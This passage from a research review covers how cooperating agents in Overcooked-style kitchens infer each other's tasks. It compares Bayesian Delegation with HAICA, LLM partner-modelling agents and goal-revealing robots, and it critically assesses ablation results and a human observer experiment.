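The counting rule changes how the cooks begin. If a shared sub-task counts twice, sharing the tomato scores 1 and has the highest prior, 0.33, against 0.25 for each way of splitting up. As long as a job takes the same time whoever does it, two cooks who count shared sub-tasks once will always start by splitting up, while two who count them twice will start together on the quickest job.

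The beliefs of Wang and colleagues' own agents converge in much the same way, although the agents had no way to communicate and no prior agreement. In one run in the kitchen with the narrow passage, both were at first unsure who should chop the lettuce, then came to rank the possibilities in the same order. Later, both considered plating the lettuce first, then switched to plating the tomato and adding the lettuce to it.

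### From an allocation to a move

An allocation specifies what an agent should do but not how to do it. Each agent uses bounded real-time dynamic programming to work that out and to compute the values of $V$ and $Q$. The method keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the cost from each state, and simulates runs until the two nearly meet or it reaches 100 runs. The optimistic estimate starts as the distance between the objects, ignoring the counters, and the pessimistic one starts as the length of the walk if nobody passes anything to anyone.

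When the most likely allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, the agent mainly has to avoid getting in its partner's way. It first predicts what the partner would do if everyone else in the kitchen stood still. It then treats those predicted movements as a fixed part of how the kitchen behaves and plans its own best route around them. If it expects its partner to come through the narrow passage with a plate, it can wait beside the entrance, at a penalty of 1, instead of walking in and having to back out.

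This calculation uses a very simple model of the partner, which assumes that the partner continues its sub-task without reacting to anyone. In fact, a partner running the same algorithm also plans around the other cook. Two agents who meet at the passage can therefore both give way, because each expects the other to come through.

When the allocation puts both cooks on the same sub-task, the agent simulates a single planner that controls both cooks and searches for the best sequence of joint actions. Each cook can move in one of four directions or stay put, so the planner has 25 combinations to choose from at each step. The agent then carries out its own part of the joint plan and relies on its partner to do the rest.

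A planner that moves both cooks can discover how to pass food, even though the kitchen has no "pass" action and cooks can't hand things to each other directly. In the kitchen that a counter cuts in two, suppose the tomato is on the left and the knife is on the right. Neither cook can carry the tomato to the knife, but the planner soon finds that the left cook can put the tomato on the dividing counter and the right cook can pick it up from the other side. In the kitchens where cooks can walk round, the planner also passes food this way if it is quicker.

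Joint planning also resolves a common deadlock in which one cook is holding a plate, the other is holding the lettuce, and one of them has to put something down before they can combine the two. An agent planning only for itself sees no gain in putting down its own object, but one that plans for both can do so because it moves the shared sub-task forward.

The two cooks may imagine different joint plans, since each plans separately and the simulated runs involve chance. One might bring the tomato to one part of the counter while the other waits at another. Because of the same randomness, two agents who have seen exactly the same moves can hold slightly different beliefs about the allocation.

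### An agent that observes itself

An agent using Bayesian Delegation infers its own sub-task as well as those of the other cooks, using only the evidence that an onlooker would have. In a 2021 book chapter, Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel for this outside viewpoint, along with Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, economists who studied how people reason as members of a team.

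The approach helps the cooks coordinate because they are more likely to settle on the same allocation if they all reason from the same evidence. In the example where both cooks step left, each had privately assigned the lettuce to the other, so their plans conflicted. They reached a shared view by looking only at what had happened in the kitchen.

An agent that infers its own task from its own movements is an odd model of a person, because someone who goes to fetch the lettuce already knows what they are doing. The method can also mislead the agent about its task. If a cook on its way to the tomato steps aside to let its partner pass, and the step happens to be towards the lettuce, the cook may become less confident that the tomato is its job. A simulated person built this way might therefore abandon a task for a reason no human would have.

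The agents also act more consistently than their partners expect. Each agent always takes the action that its planner rates highest, but with $\beta = 1.3$, the cook in the example expects its partner to make the best move about three times in four.

Another shortcoming, Wang and colleagues point out, is that when two agents share a sub-task, neither can tell when its own part is done. Suppose the left cook in the divided kitchen has to pass both the lettuce and the tomato to the right cook, who has the knife. Once the lettuce is on the counter, the left cook's part in chopping it is done, and it should get the tomato. But the sub-task isn't complete until the right cook has chopped the lettuce, and the agent has no representation of having done its share. For the same reason, it can't prepare for later sub-tasks, for example by fetching a plate before there is anything to put on it.

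The agents also cannot talk when they misunderstand each other, which Wang and colleagues list as a risk in the 2020 version of their paper. But researchers can read the beliefs that led to a mistake. If a simulated person worked like this, a researcher could look up what it thought the helper was doing at any moment, instead of guessing from its movements.

*Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) points out that Bayesian Delegation and the methods that followed it assume fixed goals. In its opening example, two people are making a salad when someone orders a burger, so one starts on the burger and tells the other to finish the salad. Bayesian Delegation resets its beliefs when the available sub-tasks change, but those sub-tasks all come from a recipe that everyone knew at the start. The agent in the 2026 paper settles changes of goal by talking with its partner, in kitchens where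 neither cook can see everything.

The other gap is that the algorithm never acts to gather information. It commits to the most likely allocation, even when another is almost as likely, and takes the action that best advances the task. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares it with a robot that chooses some of its actions so that the human's response will reveal their goal. People do this too. For example, someone unsure whether a guest means to help with the salad might slide the chopping board towards them to see how they respond.

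### Leaning towards the partner's intention

Planning for every sub-task at every step is slow. *Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) reports that when its authors ran Wang and colleagues' code on their own computer, each agent took about 28 seconds to choose an action. At that rate, a simulated person using Bayesian Delegation would need about six days to complete 500 runs of about 37 steps, which Alice can complete in less than two hours. Pöppel and colleagues were concerned with live rather than simulated partners, since a human would have made several moves while the agent was still computing its response to the first.

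Their alternative is HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents). Active inference, originally a theory about the brain, holds that an agent constantly predicts what will happen and acts to make those predictions come true. A HAICA agent has beliefs about itself at two levels. The upper level covers its goal, which is the soup it will make, and the lower level covers its intention, such as getting an onion, using the pot, delivering the soup or handing something over. The agent acts on whichever intention currently has the highest probability.

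Three influences shape the probability of each intention:

- the current goal, which makes some intentions relevant (tomato soup calls for tomatoes and a plate, but not onions)
- what the agent has inferred about its partner's intention
- what the kitchen allows at the moment (an agent with full hands can't pick anything up)

The agent first combines its own expectation with what it has inferred about its partner, a step that Pöppel and colleagues call belief resonance:

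$$P'(x) = P_{\text{own}}(x) + \kappa\,\big(P_{\text{partner}}(x) - P_{\text{own}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a possible intention, and the susceptibility parameter $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent ignores its partner, and at 1 it replaces its own expectation with its partner's. The agent then moves the result towards what the kitchen allows, and moves it further when its expectation is uncertain or conflicts with what it sees.

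Pöppel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has an order for tomato soup and notices its partner going for a plate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent initially has a 0.6 probability of going for a tomato and 0.4 of going for a plate, and is 0.9 sure that its partner wants a plate. If $\kappa$ is 0.7, the probability of going for a plate rises from 0.4 to 0.75. But the way to the plates is blocked, and if the agent gives that evidence a weight of one half, the probability for the plate falls to about 0.38, the probability for the tomato rises to about 0.62, and the agent gets the tomato.

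The agent must check the kitchen last. If the agent in the example had considered the blocked path first and its partner second, it would have favoured a plate it couldn't reach, with a weight of 0.69. Pöppel and colleagues tried this sequence, and with high values of $\kappa$ their agents mostly failed to complete any orders in the more demanding kitchens.

HAICA infers the partner's intention with a simplified form of inverse planning. For each possible intention, the agent works out the one action it would take in the partner's place. If the partner takes that action, it gets a likelihood of 0.9 under that intention, and any other action counts as a mismatch. The agent therefore doesn't have to calculate a value for every action, but it can no longer distinguish a harmless pause from a step in the wrong direction, which scored 0.20 and 0.04 in the tomato example. The method also assumes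 that the partner would act the same way as the agent, which may be a poor assumption about a human.

After each update, the agent softens its beliefs so that no possibility ever gets close to zero. With two possible soups, even complete certainty comes out as 0.88. The agent can therefore change its mind quickly when its partner does. (The formula for this step contains a $\beta$ as well, set to 2, but there it controls how sharp the beliefs are and isn't the rationality parameter.)

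The rest of HAICA is similarly simple. It has no rules about the order of recipe steps, because the agent checks the kitchen and rules out steps that aren't possible yet. The agent finds its path with an ordinary search that ignores where its partner is heading, so agents sometimes block each other. They can also undo each other's work, as when one puts an item down and the other picks it up or puts down something else. Pöppel and colleagues deal with this by making an agent less likely to return to an intention it has just abandoned. Each decision takes about a hundredth of a second, but the agents need many more steps to finish a dish in Wang and colleagues' kitchens.

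Belief resonance pulls an agent towards doing the same thing as its partner, which often isn't what a team needs. If both agents are highly susceptible to it, each tries to follow the other, so neither leads. Belief resonance works best when one agent knows something the other doesn't. In some tests, only one agent could see which soups the customers had ordered, and a susceptible partner could infer the order from the informed agent's actions.

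The same experiments give reason to doubt that cooperation requires theory of mind. With $\kappa$ set to 0, the agents ignored each other's intentions, yet pairs still made soup in a kitchen where one cook could reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots. The cook with the ingredients couldn't do anything useful except hand them over, so it did. However, Pöppel and colleagues had given the agents a hand-over intention in advance, which Wang and colleagues' agents lacked. An agent can cooperate without inferring anything about its partner if its designer has already supplied the cooperative move and the kitchen leaves few alternatives.

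### Keeping the partner's mind separate

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theory as HAICA, but its agent keeps its beliefs about itself and the world separate from its beliefs about what its partner believes. When planning, the agent first predicts what the partner would do given the partner's beliefs, then considers its own options for each of those actions, and then predicts what it and the partner would each see as a result.

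In one of the two tests, two agents on a grid of nine squares both know that there is an apple in one corner and start equally far from it. Ordinary planners both head for the apple, and only one gets it. When one agent has the extra reasoning, it expects its partner to take that apple, searches elsewhere and finds another. HAICA's formula would make an agent in this position more likely to head for the apple its partner was after. The tests are only a small demonstration, but they show that two agents can make the same correct guess about a partner and act on it very differently.

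*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) measures how well an agent predicts its partner's behaviour separately from how well it responds. It gives a language-model agent Bayesian beliefs about its partner and pairs it, in Overcooked-style kitchens, with 12 trained agents that each prefer certain jobs. It measures how often the agent correctly predicts its partner's next job, how often it switches to a complementary job within three steps of noticing that it was wrong about its partner, and how often it duplicates its partner's work. An agent could predict its partner's jobs well but still adapt slowly and duplicate work. Bayesian Delegation leaves less room for this gap because each allocation of jobs it considers includes one for the agent itself, so the agent's guess about its partner already includes a decision about what to do.

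## Does inferring a partner's task make an agent a better teammate?

To test whether inferring a partner's task helps, Wang and colleagues removed parts of Bayesian Delegation and counted how many more steps the agents needed. They ran each version 20 times, with different random seeds, in each of the nine combinations of three recipes and three kitchens. They first tested self-play in teams of two and three, then ad hoc pairing with agents of other types. None of the agents in these runs represented a person.

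### Removing one part at a time

Each of the four comparison agents lacks something that the full model has:

- **Uniform Priors** has no informed starting guess. It updates its beliefs from the cooks' actions, but begins by treating every task allocation as equally likely.
- **Fixed Beliefs** has the informed prior but never updates it from anyone's actions.
- **Divide and Conquer** infers and updates but can't represent two cooks sharing a sub-task.
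- **Greedy** has no model of its partner. It goes for whichever sub-task it can finish soonest.

In the earlier example, the tomato is nearer the knife than the lettuce is. The full model's starting probabilities range from 0.33 for each way of splitting the work to 0.11 for sharing the lettuce. Uniform Priors starts with 0.25 for all four allocations. Fixed Beliefs starts with the same probabilities as the full model but doesn't update them as the cooks move. Divide and Conquer gives each way of splitting the work 0.5. Two Greedy agents both head for the tomato.

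| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two cooks | Shuffles, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 5.3 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 13.1 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 17.2 |

A shuffle is an action that undoes the one before it, such as stepping left and then right, or picking up a plate and putting it back.

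Two cooks take 15 more steps without the informed prior (50.4 in total), but only 2.3 more (37.6) without updating, which is the part that infers anything from a partner's behaviour. The 2.3-step difference could be chance, since the two averages being compared have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 steps. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without either part, so we can't tell from their results how much updating would help on its own.

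The prior probably works so well because every reset recalculates it from the current state of the kitchen, which includes whatever the partner has done. Fixed Beliefs can therefore respond to its partner's work, a little late, without inferring the intention behind it. Uniform Priors returns to equal odds at each reset and has to infer the allocation again from a few steps of movement.

Wang and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the 2021 journal version that their results "argue for the centrality of ToM" (theory of mind) in collaboration without a central controller. If theory of mind means inferring intentions from behaviour, the average results for two cooks don't support so strong a claim. The results from the hardest kitchen and from larger teams support it better.

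The hardest case for an agent that doesn't update its beliefs is making salad in the kitchen divided by a counter. The cooks can combine and plate the chopped food in three orders. In an open kitchen, a cook whose partner has a different order in mind can often finish the dish alone. Neither cook can reach everything in the divided kitchen, so both have to settle on the same order.

Suppose one cook expects to plate the tomato first and the other expects to plate the lettuce first. If neither updates its beliefs, they can recover only by luck. If one does, it sees its partner carry the tomato towards a plate, shifts its belief to the allocations that put the tomato first, and joins in. Fixed Beliefs and Greedy agents often stayed deadlocked, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce. But all five agents did about equally well at making a plain chopped tomato in the open kitchen, a task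 that needs little coordination.

A third cook makes agreement harder everywhere, because it triples the number of possible allocations when three sub-tasks are available. With the third cook, the full model finishes less than one step sooner, while the version without updating takes longer. The gap between them grows to 6.8 steps, more than twice its standard error. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a separate Overcooked-style game. Its agents with theory of mind were better teammates than agents that saw the same kitchen but ignored everyone's intentions. In simulated teams of more than two, they did even better alongside other agents with theory of mind.

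In Wang and colleagues' results, performance drops most when agents cannot share a sub-task. Two Divide and Conquer agents update their beliefs as the full model does, yet they need as many steps as two Greedy agents, which infer nothing. Neither type can plan to pass food across the counter, so both fail in the divided kitchen. If every run there counts as the full 100 steps, both types average about 57 steps in the other two kitchens, which is still slow.

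Wang and colleagues made any agent with no available sub-task move at random, because the weaker agents otherwise tended to block each other. This greatly improved the comparison agents' performance and had no effect on the full model's.

### Partners of another type

Copies of the same agent share the same assumptions, so self-play is easier than working with a stranger. When Wang and colleagues paired each agent with the four other types, the full model averaged 48.3 steps and Uniform Priors 48.8. The standard error on each is about 0.8, so the difference is too small to show which is better. Fixed Beliefs averaged 50.0, Divide and Conquer 62.5 and Greedy 63.4.

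These averages aren't fully comparable, because each agent's own type is missing from its set of partners. With the same three partners (Fixed Beliefs, Divide and Conquer, and Greedy), the full model averages 52.1 steps and Uniform Priors 52.9, so the prior still adds very little. Having the prior in just one of the two cooks seems to be enough. A Uniform Priors agent with a full-model partner finishes in 36.6 steps, only 1.3 more than two full models.

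Updating keeps more of its value with unfamiliar partners. The clearest case is a Greedy partner, the closest of these agents to Alice in Watch-And-Help because neither infers anything about anyone else. Two Greedy agents take 71.1 steps. Replacing one with Divide and Conquer, which infers but can't share a sub-task, barely changes this (70.6). Fixed Beliefs, which can share but doesn't infer from behaviour, brings it down to 63.3, and the full model, which does both, to 58.9. Here, inference helps much only when the agent can also share sub-tasks.

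The partners were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, because all five types come from the same program, break recipes into the same sub-tasks and use the same planner to navigate. A partner that divided the work differently, or had habits the sub-task list doesn't cover, would be a harder test.

### HAICA in the same kitchens

Pöppel and colleagues added HAICA to Wang and colleagues' code. HAICA is a faster agent that favours the intention it infers its partner has. They ran the same nine combinations with 20 seeds each, and also tested Bayesian Delegation with less planning than its default, which is up to 100 simulated runs of up to 75 steps each.

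| Agent pair | Steps | Runs finished within 100 steps | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation, default planning | 36.5 | 92% | 2,112 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 2 simulations of up to 10 steps | 51.0 | 86% | 67 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 1 simulation of 1 step | 77.1 | 53% | 21 |
| HAICA, best susceptibility settings | 60.8 | 89% | 1.3 |
| HAICA, ignoring the partner's intention | 71.4 | 76% | 1.5 |

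HAICA finishes nearly as many runs as Bayesian Delegation and uses about 1/1,600 of the computing time, but it takes two-thirds more steps. Bayesian Delegation is therefore the better teammate only if its partner can pause between moves while it computes.

Bayesian Delegation uses the same estimated values to interpret a partner's moves and to choose the agent's own. Cutting back the planning can make those estimates worse and damage both, so it doesn't show how much the method depends on inference.

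The two HAICA rows are a more direct test, since they differ only in how far the agents act on what they infer. With the best settings, pairs of agents save about 11 steps and their success rate is 13 percentage points higher. However, Pöppel and colleagues chose those settings after seeing the results, taking the best of 66 pairs of values for each combination of kitchen and recipe. With only 20 runs behind each success rate, some of the chosen values will have come out best by chance. They also vary widely, with 0 and 0.3 chosen for the mixed salad in the divided kitchen, but 0.8 and 1.0 for two separate dishes in the same kitchen.

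With these settings, HAICA did better than Bayesian Delegation on the mixed salad in the two kitchens where cooks can walk around the counters. Those were Bayesian Delegation's weakest results, which is odd because the divided kitchen should make that recipe harder.

In Overcooked-AI-style soup kitchens, using inferences about a partner's task made almost no difference when both cooks could see the orders. Pöppel and colleagues awarded 20 points for each onion soup delivered in a 400-step run and 15 for each tomato soup. In the kitchen where each cook has a separate area with everything it needs, pairs that ignored each other's intentions scored 268.5 and pairs with the best settings scored 270.5, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

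Hiding the orders from one cook changed this. Scores fell when that cook ignored its partner, but nearly recovered in most of the kitchens when it followed the partner's inferred intentions. The exception was the kitchen that separates the ingredients from the pots, where the cook with the ingredients has to guess which soup to start. Its partner can only use what comes over the counter, so the partner's actions reveal little about its intentions. The informed cook did best with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1, while the best value for the uninformed cook ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

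### When the helper doesn't know the dish

Every cook in Wang and colleagues' kitchens knows the recipe, but in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, only the simulated person does. The robot has to infer which of 30 dishes the person is making. The person follows a valid sequence of steps for the dish and infers nothing about the robot. The dishes are variations on oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew, so many of them begin the same way.

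Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues built their robot to bring about what they call critical decision points, when different dishes call for different next actions. For example, if the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, it can fetch a spoon, which both need. The person's next choice is then more informative, because salt means oatmeal and sugar means a parfait.

The robot chooses its actions by looking four moves ahead, considering only the five most likely actions at each step. It scores each possible future on whether its own actions would suit many dishes and on how much it expects to learn about the person's goal. A neural network trained on 300,000 valid action sequences estimates the probability of each dish.

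Following a recipe without mistakes takes 18.7 steps on average. The pair needed 0.70 extra steps with the steering robot and 11.0 extra steps with a version of Bayesian Delegation. The second figure is more than halfway to the worst case, in which every action by the robot is useless and the person does the entire recipe. The steering robot usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than any of the alternatives.

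Ghose and colleagues attribute Bayesian Delegation's result to the overlap between recipes. The person's early actions fit many dishes, so the robot's belief stays spread across them, but it still acts on the most likely one and its mistakes accumulate. In a demonstration with a real robot and one of the researchers as its partner, the Bayesian Delegation robot poured tomato into the pan when the dish was a smoothie, and it took ten extra steps, compared with one for the steering robot.

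This is a fair criticism of an agent that commits to its best guess, but the comparison leaves out much of Bayesian Delegation. The robot and the person take turns instead of moving at the same time, and they can't share a sub-task, the ability that mattered most in Wang and colleagues' tests. The robot infers a dish rather than a task allocation, and looks two moves ahead instead of four. Neither partner may wait, so a robot that is still unsure has to act, and a wrong guess wastes a step. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, an agent can stand still and see what its partner does.

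A robot that also looked four moves ahead but chose actions mainly to shift its beliefs needed 7.02 extra steps. One that steered towards revealing moments but judged them without considering earlier actions needed 9.46, not much better than Bayesian Delegation. Steering alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage. The robot also has to remember what the pair has already done. Otherwise it might, for example, fetch a glass and a mixing spoon when no dish needs both.

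Guessing the dish correctly wasn't enough to make the robot a good teammate either. When Ghose and colleagues had it consider only how many dishes an action would suit, it predicted the dish well but kept putting off the specific jobs the person needed done, and the pair took unnecessary steps.

### Knowing what the partner is doing and acting on it

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* measures this failure as the belief-action gap. Among decisions where an agent has correctly identified its partner's current job, the gap is the share where the agent still starts or continues a job that doesn't complement the partner's.

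Goel, Ellendula and colleagues compared two agents that use a language model to choose jobs in a burrito kitchen. The first, ProAgent, predicts what its partner intends but chooses a new job only when its current one ends, becomes impossible or takes too long. If it is on its way to chop meat and its partner starts chopping meat first, it may recognise this and still carry on. The second, BayesBeliefAgent, can abandon a job partway through. It uses inverse planning to estimate its partner's job, and asks the language model for a new plan when the partner's recent moves would be very unlikely under that estimate (a probability below 0.04). It checks this before updating its belief, because an updated belief might make the moves seem likely. To avoid reacting to every odd step, it changes plan only if it was at least 65% sure of the old estimate and had held it for three updates.

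The 12 trained partners preferred certain jobs, such as washing plates or chopping, and did not explicitly infer anything about the language-model agent. In the open kitchen, ProAgent identified its partner's job correctly 78% of the time and BayesBeliefAgent 79%, but ProAgent's belief-action gap was 41%, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. ProAgent also duplicated its partner's work twice as often as BayesBeliefAgent did there. In a ring-shaped kitchen, both agents identified the job correctly 71% of the time, with gaps of 38% for ProAgent and 28% for BayesBeliefAgent.

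Further tests measured the effect of knowing about the partner separately from the effect of acting on that knowledge. With partners that favoured plating and washing in the open kitchen, an agent without any Bayesian belief scored 1,080. The score rose to 1,190 when the belief was described to the language model, to 1,405 when the agent could instead break off a job, and to 1,533 with both. Scores varied a good deal between runs, though. Adding the ability to break off a job narrowed the gap reliably in five of seven settings but raised the score reliably in only two.

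Agents that replanned much more often than BayesBeliefAgent scored about as well. One that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 and made 43 extra plans per run, compared with two for BayesBeliefAgent. BayesBeliefAgent's careful timing mostly reduces the number of calls to the language model.

Goel and colleagues also based the measure on a table, fixed in advance, of which jobs complement each other. Preparing rice complements preparing meat, for example, and doing the same job as the partner never counts as complementary, whatever the state of the kitchen. Bayesian Delegation's best results came from cooks that could share a job when this was quicker, and under such a table, some of that sharing would count as a failure.

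In the kitchen where neither cook can finish alone, the gap narrowed only from 47% to 42%, and both agents delivered almost nothing. Neither of the language models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, was consistently better, and Goel and colleagues think the model's planning is the main bottleneck. GAMMA, an agent trained by trial and error with a wide range of generated partners, doesn't infer its partner's type during play. With partners that favoured plating and washing, it scored 1,124 to BayesBeliefAgent's 663 in the ring-shaped kitchen, but 1,189 to BayesBeliefAgent's 1,533 in the open kitchen.

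## Do the model's inferences match those of human observers?

Bayesian Delegation finishes recipes quickly, but an agent that stands in for a person should also interpret its partner's movements as a person would. To test whether the algorithm does this, Wang and colleagues had people watch pairs of cooks and judge what each cook was doing, then compared their answers with the algorithm's.

### The observer experiment

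The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 whose answers to two practice questions showed they understood the instructions. The participants answered 15 questions about six scenes of two cooks at work. Each question gave the recipe, the tasks the cooks could do next and the path each cook had taken so far.

Participants then rated the possible task allocations on a slider from "not likely at all" to "certainly". In one practice question, the only task left to start was plating a tomato. The options were that the blue chef was plating it while the red chef did nothing, the reverse, or that both were plating it together. Each participant made 51 judgements in the main experiment.

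A participant's ratings for one question didn't have to add up to 1, so Wang and colleagues rescaled them to make them do so. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They then averaged the rescaled ratings over all 45 participants and correlated the averages with the probabilities from each of their five models after the same moves.

| Model | What it lacks | Correlation with people |
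|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.779 |
| Uniform Priors | An informed starting guess | 0.689 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Updating from the cooks' actions | 0.686 |
| Divide and Conquer | Shared sub-tasks | 0.556 |
| Greedy | Any model of the other cook | 0.172 |

Removing the informed prior and removing the updating weaken the model's match with human inferences about equally. In the two-cook tests, removing the prior did far more harm than removing the updating. Updating therefore seems to matter more for matching human judgments of a scene than for preparing a meal. This makes sense because a cook can respond to a chopped tomato without knowing why it is there, whereas the participants had to say what the cooks were trying to do.

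### The tomato on the counter

Wu (2021), the journal version of the paper, describes a scene in which the model's starting beliefs did not match the participants', though the model had corrected itself by the end. The cooks are preparing a tomato and a lettuce, and at the second time step the left cook moves to put the chopped tomato on the counter. The cook may be passing the tomato over to be plated, or may want free hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating the tomato had become the more probable explanation.

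A poor initial match between the model and a human observer can disappear after a few actions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model begins with a probability of 0.3 that the cooks are plating the tomato and 0.7 that they are chopping the lettuce, and the observer begins with the reverse. A cook first puts the tomato down, which is equally likely under both explanations, so the probabilities don't change. A cook then steps towards the plate and away from the lettuce. With β at 1.3 and the step costs from the earlier salad example, that step is about 17 times as likely if the cooks are plating the tomato. The model's probability for plating rises to 0.88, and the observer's rises to 0.98 if the observer updates in the same way. After a second such step, both exceed 0.99.

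By the same arithmetic, agreement at the end of a scene is weak evidence that the model infers as people do. Once the cooks' movements have made the allocation clear, any model that updates sensibly will identify it, and so will nearly everyone watching. The early, ambiguous moments are a harder test, and in this scene the model and the participants differed there. In some other scenes, the model favoured the same allocation as people did but was much more confident.

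### How good a match is 0.779?

A correlation of 0.779 means that the model accounts for about 61% of the variation in the averaged judgements. If the 51 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for both Uniform Priors and Fixed Beliefs. The judgements aren't independent, since the answers to each question have to add up to 1. But all the models were compared with the same judgements, so a paired test could detect smaller differences than a comparison with this interval can. Wang and colleagues report no such test. The full model clearly fits the judgements better than Greedy does, but its lead over the two closest alternatives is less certain.

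Zero is also the wrong baseline, because in the first conference version of the paper, a model that gave every option the same probability and never updated still reached 0.291. It could do this because the number of options varies. Each option gets 0.5 when there are two and 0.2 when there are five, and rescaling pushes the human averages in the same direction, whatever people think of the cooks.

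Wang and colleagues write that the model "was never trained on human data", but their appendix says they chose the β of 1.3 to fit this experiment. Wu describes β as the one free parameter, "optimized for correlation with human data". Fitting β can raise the correlation, though one parameter can't produce a correlation of 0.779 by itself. It also gives the full model an advantage over Fixed Beliefs, which doesn't use β because it never updates its beliefs. The first conference version used a β of 0.9 and a simpler prior, and reported a correlation of 0.732, also from 45 people making 51 judgements each. A fairer test would fit β to five of the scenes and predict people's judgements of the sixth.

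The value may not carry over to other settings either, since Baker and colleagues' best-fitting β changed between their two experiments.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between participants. Suppose half are certain that the left cook is plating the tomato and the other half are certain that the cook is about to chop the lettuce. The average is 0.5 for each, the same as the output of a model that assigns the two equal probability. A model could therefore match the average well without matching any participant. This matters for a simulated person, which has to behave like one particular person. Rescaling also erases the difference between someone who rates two options at 0.9 each and someone who rates both at 0.1 and may have thought that neither was right.

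Each question also listed the sub-tasks, so participants did not have to work them out themselves. A participant who thought a cook was just getting out of the way had no slider for that explanation. The experiment therefore tests how people spread their belief over the model's list of explanations, not whether they would have come up with the same list.

Finally, the participants watched but did not cook. Bayesian Delegation infers even an agent's own task from an observer's viewpoint, so the experiment tests the model in the role that suits it best. The result applies to judgements about who is doing what, and may not extend to how people decide what to do themselves.

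### Predicting where real players go

Another kind of test compares a model's predictions with what a recorded person actually did next, instead of with an average opinion. Tung and Roncone (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, recorded 20 people playing a one-player version of Overcooked. Each player made three soups in each of four kitchens, in any order. Whenever a player left the pot or the serving station, the program had to predict whether they were going to fetch a dish or an ingredient, and which ingredient.

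The program scored each possible destination $G$ by how much of a detour the player's path would be if they were going there:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi_{S \to Q}) - C(\xi^*_{Q \to G})\big)}{\exp\big(-C(\xi^*_{S \to G})\big)}$$

Here $\xi_{S \to Q}$ is the path walked so far, from the start $S$ to the current square $Q$, $C$ is a path's cost, and a star marks the lowest-cost path between two points. Suppose every step has a cost of 1 and the player has taken three steps. The onions were six steps from the start and are now three away, so a player who wanted onions has wasted no steps. The fish were five steps from the start and are now four away, so a player who wanted fish has wasted two. The onions score 1 and the fish score $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so the probability that the player wants onions is 0.88.

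In the experiment, the program learned the cost of each square from some of the players' paths and made predictions about the rest. Predictions based on these costs were better than those from a simple shortest-distance rule mainly when the program had seen less than 60% of a path, which is when they would be most useful to a helper.

The same prediction method also worked better in some kitchen layouts than in others. One layout came from a search for arrangements of stations and barriers that would make paths to different destinations separate early. Predictions in that layout were as good as or significantly better than those in the best of the other three, except when the program had seen 30% of the path. Wang and colleagues' correlation likewise depends on their six scenes, and the same model might have produced a different correlation on a more or less ambiguous set.

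These players cooked alone, so the study provides no evidence about how people share work. In a second experiment, 12 people reached for cubes beside a robot arm, but the program used a statistical model of hand movements rather than inverse planning.

### When people seem to follow a script

Inverse planning did worse in a test by Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), including Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also worked on Bayesian Delegation. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, they argue that people often assume others are following a routine, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, without considering their goals.

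ROTE uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It then applies Bayes' rule to weight each program by how well it fits that behaviour. The equation has the same form as in inverse planning, but a program takes the place of the goal and the planner.

Ten people acted out ten routines in a grid with coloured blocks, and 25 others watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the actors' steps about as accurately as the human observers did. It was also significantly more accurate (p < 0.001) than AutoToM, an inverse planner that has a language model propose goals and beliefs.

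The test favours scripts because the actors were following instructions such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". ROTE beat the human observers on some repetitive routines, but the observers were much better when the actor had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. AutoToM used fairly small language models to generate its hypotheses, so its poor result may be due to bad hypotheses rather than a fault in inverse planning. Jha and colleagues also tested household chores, but language models controlled the agents, so those results are not evidence about people in homes.

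People may well use both methods. In *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025) cite evidence that people who are short of time or have a lot to think about are more likely to assume that others act from habit. Wang and colleagues' participants could study a still picture of each path, but a cook whose soup is about to burn can't do that and may interpret a partner's actions more crudely than the observer experiment suggests.

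### What the relationship adds

The best recent match between inverse planning and human judgement comes from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about two people who might share something. In one story, a pair at a food truck could leave, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or both bite from it. Depending on the experiment, participants judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close their relationship was or how hard it would have been to get a knife.

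Ordinary inverse planning weighs reward against effort. Chen and colleagues added a cost for discomfort:

$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

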